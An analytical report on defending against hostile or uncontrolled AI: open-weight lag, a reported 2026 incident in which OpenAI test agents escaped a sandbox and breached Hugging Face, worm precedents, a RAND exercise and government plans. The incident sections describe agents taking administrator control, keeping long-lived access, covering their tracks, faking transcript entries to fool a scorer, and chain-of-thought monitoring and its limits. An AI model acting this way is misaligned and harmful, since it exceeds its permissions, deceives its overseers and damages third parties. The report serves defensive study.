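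The evidence supports the tools inference for defensive AI with wide authority and few filters, because even the best models act outside their permitted limits too often for that role. The same evidence is not a reason to reject a model that searches a ministry's own code and can access only that code.

### How long a defender's lead lasts

Defenders can get some benefit from the best models before most attackers have anything as good. Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, can limit access and block misuse, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

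AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on the company, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. If the length of task that frontier models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a delay of 4 to 7 months means that frontier models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can.

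GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with the same delay, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open models may reach comparable abilities in 2027. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't show whether open models will repeat the recent jumps that began with Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, another leading open model, still trailed the best closed American models.

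How much defenders can do in that time depends mostly on how fast they install patches. Suppose 10,000 machines have a flaw, a patch is ready on the first day, and each month owners fix half of the machines that are still vulnerable. After a four-month delay, 625 machines would still be vulnerable, eight times as many as the 78 left after seven months. A capable attacker may need only one vulnerable machine, so either delay could leave enough for an attack.

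When open models catch up, attacks may also become cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro was considerably weaker on The Last Ones.

The defender's lead of 4 to 7 months applies to attackers who have to wait for a public release, such as criminals and terrorist groups. A rival state may have its own closed model or steal one, which might leave the defender with no lead. The lead also wouldn't protect anyone from a developer's own model if it escaped before release, because the hostile AI would then be the most capable one available.

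### What a simulated network can't show about war

Zero Energy ended when the model gained administrative control, but an attacker in a war would still have to use that control to cause military harm. For example, it would need to know which of a port's computers run the cranes and shut them down on the day troops were due to sail. Cooling Tower is closer because it involves industrial equipment, but it is a single small site with no one working there.

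A range also tests one network at a time, so a defence that holds in every test could still fail against many simultaneous attacks. At $168 each, 1,000 attacks like GPT-6.2 Astra's would cost $168,000, which is trivial for a state, but no country has 1,000 spare security teams to respond to them.

Other features of war would help the defender. Staff at the first base to notice an intrusion could warn all the others, and commanders could disconnect a network, switch to radio or bomb the attacker's data centre. Some military networks have no link to the internet, and much of their equipment is specialised and secret, so a model would have had little chance to learn about it. Outsiders can't tell how those networks compare with Zero Energy. But an attacking state could also support its AI with spies, bribes and sabotage.

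The largest gap in these tests is that they don't measure how hard it would be to remove a model from other people's machines after a break-in. AISI's ranges measure whether a model can take over a network, and researchers can end a run by switching off a server they own.

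## Real incidents in which AI agents and computer worms had to be stopped

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to remove AI agents from its working systems without knowing whose they were or which model they ran on, a task the cyber ranges leave out. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which found out a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Hugging Face had no access to the model and OpenAI had complete access, so the incident is the best real test so far of whether failing to control an AI also means failing to defend against it.

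Both companies have published accounts, and OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. The researchers did not assess OpenAI's response, so that part relies on the company's own account.

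### The warnings OpenAI had

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the usual filters, on machines that should have had no access to the internet. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Eventually about 1,200 of them were communicating through an improvised message board on a shared server, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

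OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes several chances to stop the agents earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared server, responders discovered that the agents had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw the agents had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

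Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on warnings. That is fair for June, when the responders knew which test was responsible and let it continue. In July, OpenAI did act, but its fix was too narrow. The research model had been in training while the old message board existed, and its agents built a new one less than three days after OpenAI rebuilt the server. Wiping a machine does not remove what a model has learned. A victim that removes one group of agents has the same problem if another group from the same model arrives.

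### How Hugging Face got the agents out

Early on Saturday 11 July, the agents extracted passwords from Hugging Face's production systems. By that afternoon they could run their own commands there, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator powers over several clusters (groups of linked servers).

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company was already using a language model to sort through security data for signs of trouble, and a combination of these signs exposed the break-in. The company closed the weak points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. By 13 July it had locked the agents out. It also got Modal, a cloud company, to remove the agents from a customer's rented machine that they had hijacked to use as a base.

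Hugging Face recovered logs from the hijacked machine while it was stopping the intrusion, according to the company's account, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). This is an exception to the access inference, which assumes that an outsider has no logs from a foreign AI. With the help of GLM-5.2, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The company says AI did in hours what would usually have taken days.

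The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. The agents ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared related to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software. But the agents' last recorded action came about 33 hours, if not more, after they gained administrator powers, so an AI trying to wipe the servers would have had plenty of time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

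Hugging Face also had some luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that seemed most important in coordinating the attack. Hugging Face therefore locked out a much smaller group than it would have faced a day earlier. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that something external ended the runs, because so many stopped together and none had been discussing a shared time limit.

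After the main coordinators had gone, other agents still entered Hugging Face's private network and copied its source code. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* fell from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. A defender that disabled the leaders of such a swarm could not count on the rest to stop.

### How OpenAI found out

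When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it thought the agents might be running on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or on an unrestricted open-weight model. It had already reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets (including credentials for the monitoring tool), took control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account. OpenAI still had not connected the activity to Hugging Face.

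The link between the two companies' investigations emerged on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the point when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its records. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

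OpenAI knew which credentials its agents held, and Hugging Face knew which ones the intruder had used, so neither company could have identified the intruder so easily alone. Once they shared this information, they needed less than a day, but they were already doing business together and had little reason to expect an attack from each other. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

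Rival governments would be much slower to exchange lists of stolen passwords, and even slower to believe an apology. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. For a week after the attack, Hugging Face knew that an AI was responsible but not whose it was. A government in that position would be under great pressure to guess whose AI had attacked it.

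Hugging Face also seems to have misread the agents' purpose. It concluded that they wanted to steal the test answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring software. The mistake made no difference to the defence, because closing a flaw keeps an intruder out whatever it is looking for.

### Whether OpenAI could still stop its agents

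OpenAI could stop the agents once it recognised what was happening. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of the research machines' outside connections. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked up the weights and reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. It then found that another checkpoint (a saved version of the model) was still in use, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find and stop all the copies, even though they were on its own machines and nothing was trying to hide them.

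This counts against a strict form of the access inference, since OpenAI had failed to control the agents but could still turn them off. More surprisingly, Hugging Face, an outsider, ended the intrusion about two days after it began, while OpenAI took eight days to notice that anything was wrong. One likely reason is that Hugging Face treats any intruder as an emergency, whereas OpenAI had ordered its agents to practise cyberattacks and was used to seeing odd activity from them. OpenAI had explained away the June alert in much the same way.

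On 19 July, agents from a different model came across keys and code that earlier agents had left on the shared server, and used them to regain administrator access. This did not require any agent to have kept running in the meantime. A defender removing a hostile AI therefore has to look for stolen keys as well as copies of the AI, and assume that any key it misses still works.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, in which another AI checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI made it with hindsight and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Staff are now supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

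Such monitoring would be less useful against a model that had learned to conceal its reasoning. These agents didn't seem to try to do that, but they worked hard at falsifying the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the faked entries were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. The researchers couldn't rule out that they had missed better forgeries.

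Defenders may have to depend on an AI they have reason to doubt, as the researchers did. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. Its analysis often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted code to Hugging Face with a misleading description, and the analysis didn't make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that the model was lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Hugging Face had less of this problem because it used GLM-5.2, which came from a different developer.

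### Agents that were not trying to survive

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He thought it had behaved fairly cautiously. When Hugging Face cancelled the agents' access, one agent assumed the error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Another posted on the message board that its route no longer worked.

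The agents' dependence on OpenAI mattered even more than their mildness. They ran commands on other people's machines, but the models that produced the commands ran on OpenAI's, so stopping the runs ended the attack everywhere. If an agent had copied its model's weights to a server that OpenAI didn't control, Hugging Face might have had to remove the same agent repeatedly.

An AI can be hard to remove even if it has no drive to survive, because an agent that needs access to finish a task has a reason to keep it. The agents created extra administrator accounts and obtained access tokens valid for a year. According to noze, their activities on the last day of the attack included keeping access and covering their tracks. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board.

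Some of the agents accepted losses for the benefit of the group. An agent near the end of its computing budget might volunteer for an experiment that could ruin its chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. "Recruiter" agents looked for volunteers and sometimes pressed them hard. These copies behaved more like Salib and Goldstein's single decision-maker than like individuals that each cared mainly about themselves, so threatening to delete one of them would probably not have been much of a deterrent. However, they had only a test score to lose.

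July's events are good evidence that people can stop capable agents that depend on their developer's servers, but weak evidence about whether they could stop an AI that holds its own weights and expects people to hunt for it. One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. The attack was also unusually easy to study, because investigators had thousands of messages to read afterwards.

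### How the other incidents of 2026 compare

OpenAI's agents also accessed an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. A malicious software package from one of these models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Tests of Google's Gemini models also led to breaches. Also in July, agents in the UK AI Security Institute's runs took unapproved actions on the live internet. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has described this incident as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

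The times in the table run from the first unauthorised access unless it says otherwise.

| Incident | Detection | Attribution | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim | About 2 days | 9 days | About 2 days |
| Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | 8 days | 9 days | 8 days to begin stopping the runs, 18 days to shut down the last checkpoint |
| UK AI Security Institute | During the runs | Immediate, since the agents were its own | Within an hour of noticing |
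| Anthropic's three breaches | — | 3 to 4 months from the earliest tests to public disclosure | — |
| Medicare portal | — | 84 days until OpenAI told the government | — |

For Hugging Face, the time to attribution runs from 11 July, when the agents first breached its production systems. It would be 11 days if counted from 9 July, when the company's own reconstruction starts, and 55 days if counted from 26 May, when OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet through the shared server.

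The institute did best by a wide margin. It knew its agents were on the internet, and it had only 122 runs to watch, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Its success shows how useful a developer's access is if someone is paying attention.

The 84 days in the Medicare case are more worrying for a government than the two days at Hugging Face. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on a single machine to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours, and 84 days is about 155 times as long. If a health ministry relied on the developer to report an intrusion, a hostile AI would have finished long before the ministry heard about it. Hugging Face was safer because it could detect the agents itself.

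In all of these cases, the company or institute running the agents had an interest in stopping them. The cases are therefore weak evidence about a rival's weaponised AI, whose owner would restart any run that failed, and about copies that nobody operates. The best real evidence about such copies is much older and concerns far simpler software.

### What worms and botnets show about removal

Schneier asks how OpenAI's case differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that got out. An important difference is that OpenAI could stop its experiment. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released his program in 1988, and it was soon copying itself much faster than he had intended. According to the appeals court that later upheld his conviction, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm. But it had clogged the network, and the message arrived too late. Although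 Morris had written the program himself, he could do little more than anyone else to stop it once it was running on other people's computers.

#### Conficker

The Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it used. It infected millions of Windows computers and turned off some of their security software. Infected machines checked for instructions at web addresses that changed every day. Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to register or block those addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that could generate 50,000 addresses a day across about 110 top-level domains, most of which belonged to individual countries.

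The group got registries around the world to cooperate and largely kept the worm's authors from commanding the infected machines. It was much less successful at cleaning them. In its *Lessons Learned* report, the group called this its greatest failure. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected six years after defenders had taken over the addresses. National programmes to help owners clean their computers had made no visible difference.

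If Conficker began with roughly 10 million infected machines, the number halved only about every 22 months. The earlier patching example assumed monthly halving, which looks optimistic for home computers and neglected office machines. Conficker's leftover infections did little harm because the worm did little without orders. A weaponised AI that took its orders from a few servers might be vulnerable to the same tactic. An uncontrolled AI would not wait for instructions, so its leftover copies could keep operating if they had enough hardware.

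Hardware is also the main reason to hope for a better result with AI. Conficker could run on an ordinary office computer, but a leading AI model can't, so defenders might have to clean thousands of machines instead of millions. However, any small helper programs the AI left on ordinary computers could be as hard to remove as Conficker.

#### Emotet

Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious software on computers they had infected. In January 2021, police from eight countries, working through Europol, took over its servers. They used Emotet's own update system to send infected computers a program that would delete the malware on 25 April. The Conficker group had failed to get owners to clean their computers, but this method didn't require owners to do anything.

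This worked because the infected machines took commands from whoever controlled the servers. It could work on a weaponised AI with a central command system, if the defender could seize that system before the attacker noticed. It is unlikely to work against an AI that has stopped taking orders from anyone. The police program also left behind other malicious software that Emotet had installed. Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown, rebuilt with the help of another criminal botnet, TrickBot. The police had removed the copies, but some of the people who knew how to make more were still free. A developer that deletes every running copy of an AI faces the same risk if anyone has kept the weights.

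#### Welchia

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, that used the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and then looked for more computers to clean. Welchia is the closest real precedent for the hunter AI that Vermeer describes, though it was a simple program that followed fixed rules.

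Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but its constant search for new ones produced so much traffic that it overloaded networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Some organisations suffered more from Welchia than from Blaster. In September, the State Department had to take its system for checking visa applicants offline for several hours because of Welchia.

Welchia caused harm through the way it spread, not through what it did to Blaster. The police removed Emotet without comparable disruption because they sent their program only to infected machines, through an existing channel. Defenders with a tool for deleting a hostile AI would therefore do better to have cloud companies and network owners install it than to let it spread by itself. That would take more coordination beforehand and would miss any machine whose owner refused or couldn't be found.

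## What crisis exercises and government plans show

Governments would have to arrange that sort of coordination before an attack. In a 2025 RAND exercise, officials and analysts rehearsed a response to a hostile AI and concluded that the United States had no plan for responding and lacked the means to carry one out. The United States and China both have laws, strategies and rules for advanced AI, but these mostly cover using AI or controlling it, and contain little about fighting an AI that has already escaped.

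### RAND's rehearsal of an AI attack

Smith and colleagues ran their exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025 and published the results that October. In each two-hour run, players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the president's most senior security advisers. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, but players had to assume that technology, world politics and the weak points of American networks had barely changed.

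In the first half, players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after the government had confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through networks around the world and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate with anyone, and nobody knew their goals.

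Fifty people took part across the four runs, with a different group in each. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had only officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Because the groups differed so much, a finding from all four runs is stronger evidence than a finding from only one or two.

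In every run, players argued about who had carried out the attack, because the answer would determine what they wanted to do.

| Who players thought was responsible | What they wanted to do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| An uncontrolled AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Vital partner |

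These responses are hard to combine, but waiting for certainty before choosing one could be disastrous. If an uncontrolled AI doubled its copies every day and didn't run out of hardware, a week's delay would leave 128 times as many copies to find, and the nine days that Hugging Face needed would leave 512 times as many. Players also felt pressure to act early because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, so they favoured aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

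They avoided part of the problem by looking for measures worth taking whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Officials could start immediately, because these measures don't commit the government to a view about China as long as the machines are on American soil.

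### What the players found they lacked

Many players thought the United States couldn't cope with such an attack with what it has now. If an AI was behind it, they said, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. They prioritised three preparations: a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, infrastructure that could survive the attack, and a detailed response plan.

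The analysis would have to establish who owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. Players wanted to capture copies of the AI to study, but weren't sure whether the government should build its own team for this or partner with AI companies. They thought the country would need backup systems for finance, food and health care to get through the attack. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would also need a safe way to talk to companies and allies.

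The plan would have to include a list of what to unplug. Players had no such list, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors instead. Those are whole industries, such as energy and water, and an engineer couldn't use them to decide which pumping station to disconnect first. Players were also unsure what the shutdowns would do to the economy.

In every run, players wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who helped write the report on the exercise, published a study of such extreme options a month later. It suggests that a pulse would achieve little against an AI that had spread this far.

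Some players in every run argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and wanted a plan for developing and deploying it quickly. The country would need to know before a crisis whether a defensive AI obeys orders. GPT-6 Astra didn't always do so in AISI's simulations.

Some players thought civilians might have to destroy robots and other machines that could become dangerous, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the response depended on. Players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the chaos, so they wanted ways to deter attacks while the United States was busy with the AI.

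### How much a scripted attack can show

RAND's designers decided how far the AI had spread in the scenario, so the players' pessimism about stopping it is largely a reaction to that choice. If the scenario had confined the agents to three data centres, the same players might have ended the crisis by cutting the power. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about whether a military could defeat a hostile AI.

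The script made the defenders' task easier by telling them who the culprit was after a week. A government trying to trace agents to a hostile country might still have no answer after a month. Players in all four runs thought cooperation with China would be vital against an uncontrolled AI and wanted a back channel to Beijing ready beforehand. But nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether Beijing would use the channel or believe what it heard.

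The exercise is much better evidence about what experienced officials would need and don't have. Players had no list of systems to disconnect and didn't know whom to call to disconnect them. The exercise could show this even if the AI in its story was unrealistic. These gaps would also matter in a cyberattack by a human enemy.

Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with changes, such as giving players better-protected infrastructure or a way to attribute the attack quickly. This should help show which preparations make the most difference. Varying how far the AI has spread would be at least as useful, since that determines which countermeasures can still work.

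### What the United States has planned

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defence authorisation act, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-in-command of each of the Pentagon's armed services. The committee must meet at least every three months, write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report.

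The committee's duties fit weaponised AI best. It must develop "counter-artificial intelligence strategies" to defend against adversaries' use of advanced AI. It must also consider how people could override the Pentagon's own AI, which addresses part of the risk of losing control of those systems. But none of its duties clearly covers an AI that has escaped from a Chinese company and is not being used by anyone. The committee could still study this case, and it should, because the RAND players wanted a very different response to it than to weaponised AI.

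Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence as of 30 June that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so the lack of evidence proves little. A bigger concern is that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues warn that its busy members might delegate the job to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the hard disagreements.

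Another part of the act gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to create a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the department's major AI systems. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that leading models can handle would grow more than thirtyfold between the act's passage and January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing are excluded. A powerful defensive AI used only by a small cyber team might therefore avoid assessment, even though it would need testing more than most systems.

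Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote in the AI acceleration strategy he issued on 9 January 2026 that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues report. That may be a sensible approach to software that summarises documents, since a mistake usually does little harm and a person can correct it. It is unwise for a defensive AI with authority to break into other people's computers, because a misaligned system could do as much damage as the one it was fighting. The strategy would be safer if it distinguished between the two.

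Outside the Pentagon, Clayton's task force, officially called the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes plans for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's restrictions). The task force will also commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

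Early warning is probably the most useful of these plans for a defender, as the long delay in the Medicare case suggests. But the task force discussed no new laws at its meeting, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that gave no warning. A company also can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI hadn't noticed its own during the attack in July.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September wouldn't fill this gap. It commits them to internal controls, a safety team, outside audits and a board committee, but sets no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. That same month, the agreement with China to set up a channel for AI incidents came closer to what RAND's players asked for. The task force's recommendations and the Pentagon committee's report are both due around the beginning of February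 2027, and Congress can then check whether either contains a plan for an AI that nobody controls.

### What China and American allies have planned

China's regulators have described the danger of an uncontrolled AI more directly than Congress did. In September 2024, an AI safety framework written under the guidance of the country's internet regulator warned that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and seek power, and could end up competing with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the regulator's 2025 version added a warning that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence might come first. The 2025 version also made preventing loss of control a principle of Chinese AI governance. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

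Guidelines from May 2026 turn some of this into instructions for companies that build agents. Developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines cover most of the defender's five tasks but leave out attribution. That makes sense for a company dealing with its own agent, but it would be a serious omission for a defence ministry dealing with somebody else's. China also has the emergency guide of September 2025 for generative AI services.

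China's guidelines apply to developers and users and don't cover how soldiers or intelligence officers would remove a hostile AI from Chinese networks. Written rules also don't guarantee control. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

Chinese officials also fear weaponised AI. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. If one of those models escaped and reached a Chinese power company, officials who already saw it as a threat might find it hard to believe that it had escaped on its own.

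Britain's most visible preparation is its testing. AISI and the NCSC can give early warning of what hostile AI could do, as they did with Zero Energy, and AISI has already had to contain agents of its own. NATO has dealt mainly with its members' own AI. One of the principles the allies agreed in 2021 is that they should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. This would help if an allied system failed, but it does not enable them to switch off an enemy's system.

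### How far armed forces control the AI they already use

The Pentagon is giving its workforce AI much faster than it is staffing the office that oversees the technology. The department has rolled out a platform called GenAI.mil and made its use mandatory (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Hegseth's strategy is to give all three million of the department's civilian and military staff access to leading models.

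In February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) draws these figures from an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council meant to help parts of the department share advice didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties.

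Someone has to test military AI systems, find out why one misbehaved and warn other units that use the same model. With so few people, the Pentagon will probably do that work slowly or leave it to each service. The empty posts and missed meetings don't prove that any military AI is out of control.

The Pentagon has stricter rules for autonomous weapons. Under its Directive 3000.09, designers must allow commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials normally have to approve a weapon before development and again before use. However, the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for an "urgent military need". An attack by a hostile AI would clearly qualify, so the review could be waived just when officers were most tempted to use an untested system. Congress now requires notice of a waiver within 30 days, which would be far too late to make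 a difference in a fast cyberattack.

In September, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, urged the Pentagon to guarantee that it could immediately disable AI systems in defence infrastructure, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *美國會議員呼籲五角大樓確保可以禁用人工智能的能力* (2026). The Pentagon had adopted a similar principle in 2020, when it committed to being able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. It is harder to show that each system can actually be shut off and that the military can carry on without that system. If an air base's logistics depend on an AI, switching it off during an attack could help the enemy.

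### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. CNN reported this on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot's answer, which combined public information with secret intercepted communications, was that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

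Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* adds that military planes were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. One source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war". That claim is a guess about how China would have reacted, and the Pentagon has declined to comment on the details.

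The chatbot was still under human control. It only answered an analyst's question, and officials could reject its answer. But the operation's planners acted on the answer without checking it. An off-switch like the one Luna wants wouldn't have helped, because the false claim was already circulating in a report. The military needed a reliable way to check AI's conclusions, and intelligence experts told CNN that the US government has no single standard for doing this.

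Even so, the incident is a warning for anyone defending against a hostile AI. Officials would almost certainly use AI to help identify their attacker, as Hugging Face and the outside investigators did in July. If a chatbot wrongly blamed China and somebody turned its answer into an ordinary-looking intelligence report, the president's advisers might start preparing for war when they needed Chinese help. The ship report was an accident, but a hostile AI inside a government network could plant a false lead deliberately.

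One safeguard would be to require every such report to show which conclusions came from an AI and which original documents support them. A second analyst could then check those documents without relying on the first chatbot. This would take time, but the case of the planes over the Middle East suggests that checking too little can also be dangerous.

### How the plans compare with the Los Alamos recommendations

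In November 2025, Generous and colleagues recommended that the government work with AI companies to monitor the danger of an uncontrolled AI, and that it study rogue AI in realistic conditions on an air-gapped machine. They also called for better operational security, dedicated response teams, and resources placed where the teams could reach them quickly. They thought all of this would need supporting legislation.

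| Los Alamos recommendation | Closest American measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Clayton's planned early-warning system | It depends on companies noticing and reporting problems |
| Isolated study | AI sandboxes at the Pentagon | Their purpose is training staff and developing tools |
| Operational security | Guidance on protecting advanced AI | It deals with theft and sabotage, not what models learn about defence plans |
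| Dedicated teams | The Pentagon committee and Clayton's task force | Both make policy and recommendations |

The sandboxes come from the same defence act as the Pentagon committee. They are secure, isolated computer systems where staff can experiment with AI without affecting real operations, so the military could adapt some of them to study hostile agents. Researchers could release an open-weight model into a copy of a military network, then measure how long a team took to find and remove it. AISI's ranges don't measure this, and RAND's players could only discuss it.

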